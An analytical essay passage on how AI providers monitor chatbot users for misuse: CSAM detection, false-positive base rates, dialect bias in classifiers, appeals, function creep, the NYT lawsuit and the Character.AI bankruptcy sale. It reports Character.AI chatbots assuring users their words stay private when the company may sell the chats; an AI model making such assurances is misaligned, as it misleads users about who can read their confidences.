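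Anthropic and OpenAI are now introducing systems that look for patterns while the customer holds the data. Anthropic designed its version with more than 100 companies, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and flags go to the customer's own staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar service for eligible business customers. People with ordinary subscriptions don't have this option, though their medical questions are no less sensitive than a bank's records.

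### Child sexual abuse material

No contract exempts a customer from scans for child sexual abuse material. If OpenAI's software flags an uploaded image, the company keeps it for manual review, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement, because US law requires providers to report apparent cases.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists *hash-matching* among the company's detection methods. Software turns a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images. Classifiers can also find illegal images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI (2025) says it uses a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation.

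Reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which works with the police. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that providers include the suspect's account identifiers, email address and phone number, the image or prompt, the times and location signals, and device identifiers where available and lawful. It also recommends that a person review the case before any report, and that providers send enough of the chat to make its meaning clear but leave out unnecessary personal data. That last recommendation is sensible for referrals about violence too.

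Monitoring for child sexual abuse material is the easiest part of misuse monitoring to defend when it involves images. An illegal image is usually illegal whoever holds it, so a provider can learn a good deal from a hash match without profiling the user. Text is harder to interpret because a survivor describing childhood abuse may use some of the same words as an offender, and only a reader with the context can tell them apart. OpenAI's document contains no figures for how many reports it sends or how many flags its reviewers reject, so outsiders can't judge from it how often the two are confused. OpenAI also wants US states to make clear that trying to generate such material is a crime even if the model refuses, and a refused prompt could then be evidence.

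### Three people whose work looks like misuse

Suppose a company hires a security researcher to break into its network and find the weak points. The researcher's requests to a chatbot look just like an attacker's. The researcher has the company's permission, but the chatbot's provider has never seen the contract that grants it. To keep access to the strongest tools, the researcher may have to prove their identity and employer, and let the provider store details of flaws that the company has not yet repaired. Professional norms require the researcher to share those findings only with the company. The provider would then also hold information about the company, which may not know this.

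A user's professional standing also doesn't rule out misuse. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they were extorting.

If a biologist asked an AI for help with a grant application, the provider would learn the unpublished idea, the institution and perhaps the funder, and might pass some of this to a government. Funders and their reviewers normally keep such ideas confidential. Anthropic writes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value, and that seeing such work early could support policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. The biologist shared the plan to get a better draft. Using it as intelligence is a new purpose that few applicants would expect. This use may be justified for work that could start a pandemic, but a provider should limit it to such work and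 tell users in advance.

The third person is a journalist investigating Russian propaganda. They use a VPN, read Telegram channels all day and ask for summaries in Russian, much as one of the banned operators did. The journalist could clear up a suspicion by naming their newspaper, but a reviewer who opens the chats may also read the words of a source the journalist promised to keep secret. The source has not agreed to the review and could go to prison if those words got out.

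The journalist has the best claim to be left alone. Summarising a public channel is not a dangerous capability, so a provider has little reason to demand proof of identity for it. An influence campaign is wrong because it involves publishing under false pretences, and a provider can look for that in published material before it reads anyone's notes.

How much privacy users give up to this monitoring depends partly on who pays for the account. A bank's security team may soon be able to keep its logs in its own cloud and review its own flags. If a freelance researcher or journalist on a consumer plan is flagged, the provider's staff will do the review.

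### What has the wider monitoring found?

Providers argue, with good evidence, that they can see planning that victims and governments cannot. Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage operation that used AI at every stage and had targeted more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and makers of drone parts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) also reports that one user's requests to edit status reports led OpenAI to evidence of a large Chinese law-enforcement effort to suppress dissent.

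The danger has also grown. In October 2025, CyberScoop reported that the hackers OpenAI had banned were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. By September 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. Monitoring can also protect customers. One hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen credentials, so the activity would have appeared to come from the credentials' rightful owners.

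In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time found a *zero-day exploit* that it believes someone developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented a wide-scale attack. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant division investigated and on separate research, as well as on Gemini, so it is only partly evidence for monitoring chatbot users.

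Detecting misuse doesn't always stop the harm. The operator behind the blocked virus application returned within days of being banned. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local computers, so the ban did not affect it. Anthropic takes its biology cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models, not that Claude is now bringing a biological attack closer.

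The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones for its September report. For another study, it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 and that had enough detail to analyse. Neither publication shows how many people's conversations investigators read before deciding that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search started from where people worked, whereas the investigation of the Russian campaign started from suspicious posts and the investigation of the virus case started from a blocked request.

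On this evidence, a specific sign of misuse is a good reason to look across a user's other chats and accounts, but the user's employer, nationality or language is a poor one. Checking every request about dangerous biology is justified because missing a single one could lead to mass death. A classifier can do most of this checking as requests arrive. The checking doesn't require keeping months of records on every biologist, or looking more closely at someone because their university has a military partner.

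## What does monitoring do to people who pose no danger?

Even a classifier that looks for specific signs of danger will flag people who aren't dangerous. How many harmless people it flags depends on both its accuracy and how rare the danger is. The worst result for them is a visit from armed police. More often, they lose an account, have their chats read by a stranger, or stop asking about things that worry them.

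### Why most flags for a rare danger are wrong

The *base rate* is the share of all users who have the property the provider is looking for, such as planning an attack. The *detection rate* is the share of those people whom the classifier flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Together they give the share of flags that are correct:

share correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

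The top line counts the correct flags and the bottom line counts all flags, both as a share of users.

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The other numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose one user in a million is planning violence, which makes 1,200 people, and a classifier detects 95% of them, or 1,140. Suppose it also flags only 0.1% of the other users, or about 1.2 million people. About 99.9% of the people it flags would then be harmless.

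Human review makes the flags much more accurate. If reviewers keep 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones, 1,026 dangerous people and about 12,000 harmless ones remain flagged, so about 8% of the remaining flags are correct. But the reviewers have to read the chats of 1.2 million harmless people. At an assumed five minutes per person, that would take 2,500 reviewers a full working week.

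The result also changes a lot with the assumed base rate. In this table, everything else stays the same.

| Assumed base rate | Users planning violence | Correct flags before review | Correct flags after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 0.9% | 46% |

Accuracy tests can hide this effect, because researchers usually test classifiers on data in which the danger is common. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), for example, tested how well three language models sorted more than 2,000 messages into six kinds of crisis. The messages came from 12 public datasets of conversations about mental health. People in crisis surely make up a far larger share of such a collection than of ordinary chatbot traffic, so a model's flags would be right more often in the test than in use.

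*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) projects what share of flags from three safety models would be correct at different frequencies of crisis messages. One of the models, a filter from the health technology company Verily, has a second stage that identifies the type of crisis. In a test on 898 messages, that stage assigned 82 labels wrongly and missed 43.

OpenAI's filter must be much stricter than the example's. The company made just over 200 referrals in three months, while the example leaves about 13,000 people after one pass through a week's users. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

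A strict filter misses more of the people it is meant to find. If 1,200 users were planning violence and all 200 referrals were correct, OpenAI failed to report 1,000 of them. If half the referrals were correct, it failed to report 1,100. Some of the unreported users may have lost their accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. But if only one in ten million users was planning violence, there were 120 people to find, and at least 80 of the referrals were of people who weren't planning violence.

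These figures also cover only one run of the classifier. If it ran every week and its mistakes were random, about 5% of harmless users, some 60 million people, would get at least one flag within a year. It probably flags the same harmless people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and people who swear a lot. Fewer people would then get a flag, but a reviewer who checks their history could mistake a series of old false flags for a pattern of dangerous behavior.

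### A common trait and a larger burden

Age inference is used to find minors, who are much more common. A service might have 100 million accounts, 10% of them held by minors. If its model detects 90% of the minors and misclassifies 5% of the adults, it will label 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults as under 18 and leave 1 million minors in the adult version.

Two thirds of these flags are correct, compared with one in a thousand violence flags before review. But each adult has a one in twenty chance of being wrongly labeled, fifty times a harmless user's chance of being flagged for violence. The share of correct flags shows how far a provider can trust any one flag, but a company that published only that figure would leave out the 4.5 million adults who are wrongly labeled.

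A flag with an 8% chance of being right may justify a second look by an expert, but it is a poor reason to send police to someone's home. Even a 67% chance, though good enough for hiding gory stories, is hardly enough to lock an adult out of their account. According to its help page on deactivated accounts, OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to finish age verification and disables the accounts of those who miss the deadline until they finish.

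### Whose ordinary messages look dangerous?

Some groups get more than their share of false positives. Researchers have known since at least 2019 that software for detecting abuse makes more mistakes on African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early work. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

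More recent tests have found similar gaps. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model wrongly flagged posts in African American English more often than posts in Standard American English at every threshold, so a provider could not remove the gap by changing the threshold. But the median score for posts in African American English was only about 0.05 out of 1, so a typical post would pass at any sensible threshold. The extra flags came from posts with unusually high scores.

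A threat classifier has to assess tone as well as words, and software can misread tone. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that detect emotions in text. One, SpanEmo, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on text with little African American English and 60% on text with a lot of it. False positives for positive emotions were less common in text with more of the dialect, and a small OpenAI model missed joy in it at least three times as often as in General American English. Such a model would be unreliable for telling whether the worker who wrote about killing Daniel was furious or joking.

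The size of the gap varies between systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on prompts in five English dialects:

- PromptGuard wrongly restricted about 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23 percentage points more than in Standard American English.
- NSFW-T had a gap of 28 points for Chicano English.
- SLD restricted fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in African American English and had almost no gap, though a filter that so rarely restricts harmless prompts has little room for one.

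The gaps for Indian English were close to zero. Similar amounts of typing error did not explain the results, so the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling.

Part of the measured inequality comes from how researchers build their tests. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM wrongly classed 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hate speech, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. In sentences that differed only in the group they named, the excess error rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the model's 13 mistakes involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed for use among themselves, and the test included reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

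The matched comparison is the fairer way to test whether a model reacts to the name of a group. But people do use reclaimed words with chatbots, and they can still be flagged for them even though the model treats matched sentences more evenly. The differences between groups in how much hate speech the models missed mostly remained after matching, so some groups may also get less protection than others.

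None of these tests used a provider's own violence classifier, which may do better. If it has a similar weakness, and 10% of users write in a dialect that doubles their false positive rate, those users will receive about 18% of the false flags.

Human review may correct such mistakes or repeat them. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, people who labelled tweets were less likely to call one offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect. A later study found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Telling reviewers each user's probable ethnicity would require the provider to infer another sensitive trait, so hiring reviewers who know the dialects would be better.

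A crisis classifier is meant to react to the things people with a mental illness write about. Someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years and discusses them calmly might trigger it every week. Age inference could mistake an adult with a learning disability for a minor if they ask for simple explanations or help with schoolwork.

Providers could test whether a monitoring model's predictions depend on who the writer is. *HALF* (2025) includes such a test for suicide-risk models. Software removes clues about the writer from a post, then adds back 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age group. If the prediction changes, the model is reacting to those traits. A provider could run the same test with diagnoses and disabilities.

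### Do people hold back when they expect a reader?

Monitoring can also affect people it never flags. If they expect someone to be watching, they may avoid asking lawful questions. Researchers call this a *chilling effect*.

The best-known evidence comes from 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as terrorism before and after the disclosures. Traffic fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison. Later research on self-censorship, including *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), cites this work.

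Penney measured what people did, which is better evidence than what they say they would do. But the news also affects how many people read about terrorism, so it may have caused some of the fall. Chatbot users are also in a different situation from the readers Penney studied. Those readers had reason to fear a government, whereas a chatbot user is confiding in a company that may be helping them at the same moment.

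Recent studies show that some chatbot users worry about being watched. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) asked women who used AI for information about sexual and reproductive health what concerned them. Nine were concerned about government access to such conversations, including those about abortion. One imagined officials using an IP address to work out that "this person is in Texas". Others expected abortion chats to be handled like any other, or with extra care, and 13 were comfortable with the inferences a chatbot might draw about them.

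People with AI partners seem to worry more about people they know than about companies. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), 11 participants feared that other people, especially friends, family or colleagues, might see their chats, and seven worried about how platforms monitored and used their data. One feared being reported for expressing political dissatisfaction. Some participants felt that moderation limited what they could safely tell their partners.

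Telling users that people may read their chats can make them hold back. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes a user of Google's Bard (now Gemini) who advised others not to enter anything private because Google had warned that human reviewers processed conversations. Some users noted that ChatGPT gave no similar warning. People who censor themselves after a clear warning are at least making an informed choice, while ChatGPT's users may well have written more freely only because they didn't know who might read their chats.

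Surveys give conflicting impressions of how much people already hold back. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which users rarely shared information about their health, lifestyle or beliefs. Yet nearly half of the ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey had asked for health or wellness advice. Perhaps people don't think of asking for health advice as sharing health information.

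These studies don't measure the size of any chilling effect on chatbot users. They record what people fear or remember, and they don't compare users who expect monitoring with similar users who don't. A study of current users also misses anyone who has stopped using chatbots because of monitoring.

The size of the effect matters most for people in distress, who may seek less help if they expect to be reported. These studies did not test that, but there is reason to suspect it because patients sometimes hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians for a similar reason. Monitoring could also make some people more willing to seek help, since they may write to a chatbot partly in the hope that somebody will notice.

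Even a small effect could involve many people. If a million people a week talked to a chatbot about suicide, and fear of being reported made 1% of them stop, that would be 10,000 people, some of whom would talk to a friend instead and some to nobody. Researchers could estimate the real figure by showing randomly chosen users different, accurate descriptions of when the provider contacts anyone, then comparing how openly they wrote about distress. They would need to have crisis support ready for every participant.

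People respond to what they think the rule is, and they may be wrong. OpenAI refers adults to the police only for threats to others, but a suicidal adult who doesn't know this may stay silent for fear of being reported. The company could easily state this limit inside the chatbot.

### What can a wrongly flagged user do?

Users may not find out that they were flagged, or why. OpenAI says it "may notify you with details and reasons" if it takes enforcement action, but it does not guarantee an explanation. If a reviewer dismisses a flag, no enforcement action follows, and the user will normally never hear about it.

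The stated reason may also be vague. The violations listed on OpenAI's help page include "violence and self-harm", a category that could cover a would-be attacker, a novelist and someone in despair. To appeal effectively, a banned user would need to know which conversation caused the ban and how the reviewer understood it.

A banned user can appeal through a link in the notification email, or through an online form if the email is lost. OpenAI lets users contest warnings the same way. Anthropic requires people to log in with the banned account to open its appeal form, and its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says replies are taking longer than usual because of a recent launch.

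Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. The percentages here follow from its rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

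Anthropic (2025) covers the first of these periods, and Anthropic (2026) covers the second. In the third, which Anthropic reported on in July 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to admit its mistakes.

The 42,000 successful appeals are probably a minimum for the number of wrongful bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been 1.2 million mistakes in six months. That is almost certainly too high, because innocent users have the most reason to appeal. The totals also include bans for using Claude from unsupported countries and for other breaches of its terms. Anthropic does not break down its mistakes by the reason for the ban, or by the user's language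 or dialect.

An appeal is of little use if nobody considers it properly. In June 2026, an OpenAI support account confirmed in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the company's forum, that OpenAI had incorrectly deactivated some accounts because of a known issue. One user in the thread had already appealed and received what they described as an automated rejection. This is one person's report, but it is a good reason to have a human read appeals.

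Appealing can also require the user to give up more privacy. OpenAI asks for relevant context about how the person used the service, which could lead a journalist or a security researcher to reveal an investigation or a client. Appealing is also harder for users who don't write English well, because OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* asks people to write in English, and the company replies in English even when they don't. Someone flagged over a Polish idiom would have to explain it in English or rely on OpenAI's translation software.

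OpenAI promises to reverse its enforcement action when an appeal succeeds. That restores the account but doesn't correct what other people have already learned. The enforcement actions it lists don't include police referrals or alerts to parents, and it doesn't promise to tell police or parents that it was wrong, or to delete the score that caused the mistake. A provider may have good reason to delay telling a suspect about a referral, because a dangerous person might destroy evidence or act sooner. That reason no longer applies once the provider knows it reported the wrong person, and the provider should send a correction to everyone who received the report.

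Corrections also matter for child-safety reports, which far outnumber referrals over violence. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline and Anthropic sent 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. The classifier is probably more likely than image matching to make a mistake, for example by flagging a photo that a parent uploads to ask about a child's rash. That parent might win back the account on appeal while the report stayed with the police. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of its reports turned out to be wrong.

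## Where does data collected for safety go afterwards?

A provider can quickly restore a wrongly banned account, but it may keep the flag, the saved conversation and the score behind the ban for years. During that time, engineers can train models on these records, lawyers and police can demand them, a buyer of the company can acquire them, and thieves can steal them. All of these people want ordinary chats too, so it is easy to blame safety monitoring for things that would have happened without it.

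### What counts as function creep?

Hundreds of publications a year complain of function creep, but until recently nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Koops also asked why people call one expansion creep and another innovation. The definition suggests that a system has only grown if it does the same job for more people, but has crept if it turns into a different kind of system so gradually that nobody gets a chance to object.

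A change of purpose is different when users agree to it. If a provider asks users whether it may use their chats for medical research and includes only those who say yes, the purpose changes completely, but everyone has had a chance to refuse. Announcing a change without offering a choice falls somewhere in between. For example, OpenAI announced that it would use its age label to limit answers about weapons, but users could not decline the change.

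A use of data is function creep if it changes the recipient, the purpose or the consequence for the user in a way the user could not have foreseen or agreed to when they shared the information. Function creep may still be justified. European law has its own rule on reusing data, called purpose limitation.

The reason the provider still had the data also matters. It may have collected the data for safety, kept it longer for safety, or merely stored it with everything else. A leak of ordinary chats is a good reason to store fewer chats, but it doesn't show that anyone misused safety data.

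| Where the data goes | Why the provider has it | What changes | Could users foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Flagged for safety, and often kept longer for it | The purpose, slightly | Only if they read the retention rules |
| General models | Merely held | The purpose | Usually, though many never look at the setting |
| Advertising | Merely held, apart from the age label | The purpose | Not when they wrote their older chats |
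| Civil lawsuits | Mostly merely held | The recipient and the purpose | Hardly |
| Police warrants | Mostly merely held; flagged chats may last longer | The recipient, the purpose and the consequence | In general terms |
| Buyer of the company | Merely held | The recipient, and perhaps the purpose | Disputed |
| Thieves | Merely held, or collected for age checks | Everything | Only as a risk |

### Training and advertising

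At Anthropic, flagged chats can become training examples for the next classifier even if the user has opted out of training. The chats stay within the same company and the new purpose is close to the original one, so their use has expanded only slightly, if at all. This usually has no effect on the user. But if a chat was flagged by mistake and no reviewer corrected it, the classifier may learn to make the same mistake about other people.

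General training mostly uses chats that the provider stored but did not flag for safety. The line between safety data and product data is blurred, because a provider could use either label for the chats that train a chatbot to refuse requests such as planning an attack. No provider is known to have moved flagged chats into general training against a user's wishes, though outsiders would find this hard to detect.

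OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation and could also draw on past chats, but that advertisers would receive only totals, such as views and clicks. People who used ChatGPT in 2024 had little reason to expect this new use of their conversations, because Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort" that year. OpenAI did announce the change, and most of the data involved is unrelated to safety.

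The age label is the exception. OpenAI shows no advertisements to users it predicts are under 18, so a score it computes for safety now helps decide who sees them. This reuse protects teenagers, but OpenAI could also use the label to select people for an advertising audience, without any new data. That would be a clear case of function creep, though OpenAI has not announced any such plan.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

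*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the output might be evidence. Until that requirement ended in September, more than four months later, OpenAI had to keep chats that users deleted from their history.

OpenAI gives its side of the dispute in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). It says the newspaper also demanded conversations, first 1.4 billion and later 20 million that OpenAI had sampled at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The newspaper hoped to find people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only chats that might contain text from the newspaper's articles, but the newspaper refused. Its lawyers pointed out that another AI company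 had agreed to hand over 5 million chats in a different case.

OpenAI ran the sample through a process to remove names, passwords and other identifying details, and wanted the newspaper's lawyers and consultants to read it only in a secure environment. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order to produce the whole de-identified sample.

OpenAI had its own reasons to want a narrow search, and a plaintiff has good reason not to let its opponent choose the evidence. But nearly all of the people in a random sample of 20 million chats have no connection to the lawsuit. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a divorce in 2023 had little reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers might read the conversation. OpenAI wasn't holding the chats for safety, though. Their use in the lawsuit also isn't function creep in Koops's sense, because a court imposed it and OpenAI's system went on doing what it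 did before.

British Columbia's request for the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, which OpenAI refused, is more relevant to safety monitoring. The province wants material that OpenAI had already examined for safety, to judge whether the company acted well enough. This seems a much better reason to disclose chats than a search for paywall evasion, because the chats requested concern one account and bear directly on the claim.

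### When the police ask

Police can also obtain records without a referral, by starting with a suspect or a crime and serving the provider with a warrant. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known case of US federal investigators using a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. They were looking for the administrator of websites that distributed child abuse material. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, which were useful to investigators only because OpenAI had kept them with an account.

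OpenAI held those records as part of its ordinary service. Most people know the police can get phone and email records with a judge's approval, so they can fairly easily foresee a warrant for chats. Governments are also asking OpenAI for users' conversations more often.

Safety monitoring can add to what police obtain with a warrant. Suppose the office worker from the first section used Claude, a safety system flagged the message about Daniel, and the worker deleted the chat that evening. Eighteen months later, somebody attacks Daniel. Because of the flag, Anthropic may still have the sentence "I could kill Daniel", which it would otherwise have deleted long before, along with a score rating it as a threat. The worker may be innocent, and the message may help show that, since the rest of it asked for help with HR. But a detective or a jury could easily give the score more weight than it deserves.

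### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its users typically spend two hours a day on the app, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Many of them treat the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners.

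Character.AI put most of its business up for sale as one package. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* lists the contents as the app, the AI models, the user accounts, the advertising data and the chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, made the opening bid of $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI then named the investment firm Octave Advisors.

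Character.ai's first deal depended on a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred without asking them for consent again. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed. Forty-two attorneys general objected. They say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

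Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid. Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International reported that $24.7 million of this was cash (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). Disney is paying another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the company's technology. The court still has to approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

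Character.AI argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer of user chats in its bankruptcy sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies calls the policy "ambiguous" and quotes the chatbot telling a user who asked about sharing, "Not without your explicit permission." In another test, described in Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". A chatbot's improvised promises may not bind the company, but they are good evidence of what users believed, because far more people will have asked the chatbot than read the policy.

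The company replies that it is not selling data to a data buyer, and that chat histories have to move if people are to keep their accounts and characters. That argument is reasonable for active users, many of whom would hate to lose a companion, but weaker for people who have left. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least 9 million of the 21 million American accounts are probably idle in any given month. The owners of those idle accounts gain nothing from the transfer. The new company could ask active users for consent the next time they open the app.

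Character.AI held the chats to run its service, so none of this shows a misuse of safety data. Safety records do matter to one term of the sale, which excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. That term protects only users the company knows are under 18. If a 14-year-old entered a false date of birth and the company never noticed, their chats will go to the buyer with those of the adults. In this case, better age inference would give a child more privacy.

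Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the North Carolina attorney general, the court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. The ombudsman can advise the judge on conditions for selling the chats. The models present a different problem, because deleting a teenager's chats would not remove whatever a model had already learned from them. Jones argues that the company may have built the models from data it had no right to use, and wants the court to pause the sale until that is settled.

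### Breaches

The damage from a breach depends on how much data the provider has stored, and safety monitoring can add to that. A breach isn't function creep, though, because stealing data doesn't change what the system is for.

In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chat histories. DeepSeek had those logs because it ran a chatbot, and there is no sign that it kept them for safety.

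The clearest case of harm from safety data comes from Discord, a messaging platform rather than an AI service. In October 2025 it disclosed that an attacker had compromised a customer-service contractor, and that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, and users had sent them only because an age check required it or had gone wrong. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor takes a similar risk when verifying their age with Persona, though Persona's short deletion period reduces it.

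### Why safety data finds new uses

An article published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, though most writers treat it as an exception. On this view, people build such systems to be adaptable, so we should expect them to acquire new uses. That describes labels and scores well, but it is less helpful for judging a particular change, because a change that users agreed to and one that nobody noticed would both count as normal, whereas Koops's definition distinguishes them.

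Providers keep data collected for safety partly because storing a conversation for another year costs them almost nothing. Deciding what to delete takes staff time and risks losing something useful, such as old cases they may want to recheck.

Labels are even easier to reuse than conversations. To tell from raw chats whether a user is a teenager, an engineer has to build and test a model. Once another team has done that, the answer is stored in a database field that a new rule can use with a line or two of code. The label also leaves out how uncertain the model was, so scores of 0.55 and 0.99 may both appear as "under 18".

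Companies also tend to add new uses after tragedies. OpenAI's age prediction followed the Raine lawsuit, and its promise to catch banned users who return followed Tumbler Ridge. But events rarely push a company to drop a use, since a year in which a scan finds nothing leads to no headlines or lawsuits. The number of uses can therefore keep rising even if each addition was sensible.

Liability also gives providers a reason to use safety data more widely, because a plaintiff can point to any flag that a provider failed to act on, as British Columbia has done. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a provider to use each score for more decisions, but might also tell it to hold less data.

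### The enzyme dispute

No one can apply the test for function creep without knowing what the provider did with the data. Outsiders usually have only the provider's word for that, and a dispute in September 2026 showed how little they can do to check it.

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced a finding by about 950 Claude agents that had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. The agents had found a repeating pattern next to a known type of enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern was similar to the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its work, but it had used Claude to write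 code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished results with it.

Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, though he did not allege deliberate copying. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he thinks the search probably involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic suggested, but says he cannot show that it took anything from him. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them.

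The match between the two findings doesn't show whether the model was trained on Mestre's chats. Earlier studies had already described the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times* that "many of us know about these systems". A capable model could have found the repeats without seeing the chats.

Anthropic's denial is just as hard to test. Its statement about access covers only the biology team. Other staff do investigate biologists' accounts, as they did after the blocked virus application, so some employees can open such chats. Mestre has to trust that an internal barrier keeps those chats from the biology team. It is plausible that Anthropic has one, as any careful company would, but users can't tell whether it works.

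The statement about training has a similar weakness. Anthropic's settings allow it to train on consumer chats unless the user objects, so its policy permits what the company says it did not do. A company need not use every permission it has, so the policy neither contradicts nor confirms the denial. An independent auditor with the training records and the logs of who opened which chats could settle most of the question. Comparing the discoveries themselves would also require Mestre to show someone the unpublished work he wanted to protect.

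OpenAI faced a similar question that month. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a day later OpenAI announced that its agents had solved it. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained on what he and his collaborators had typed into its tools. *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the results before they were public.

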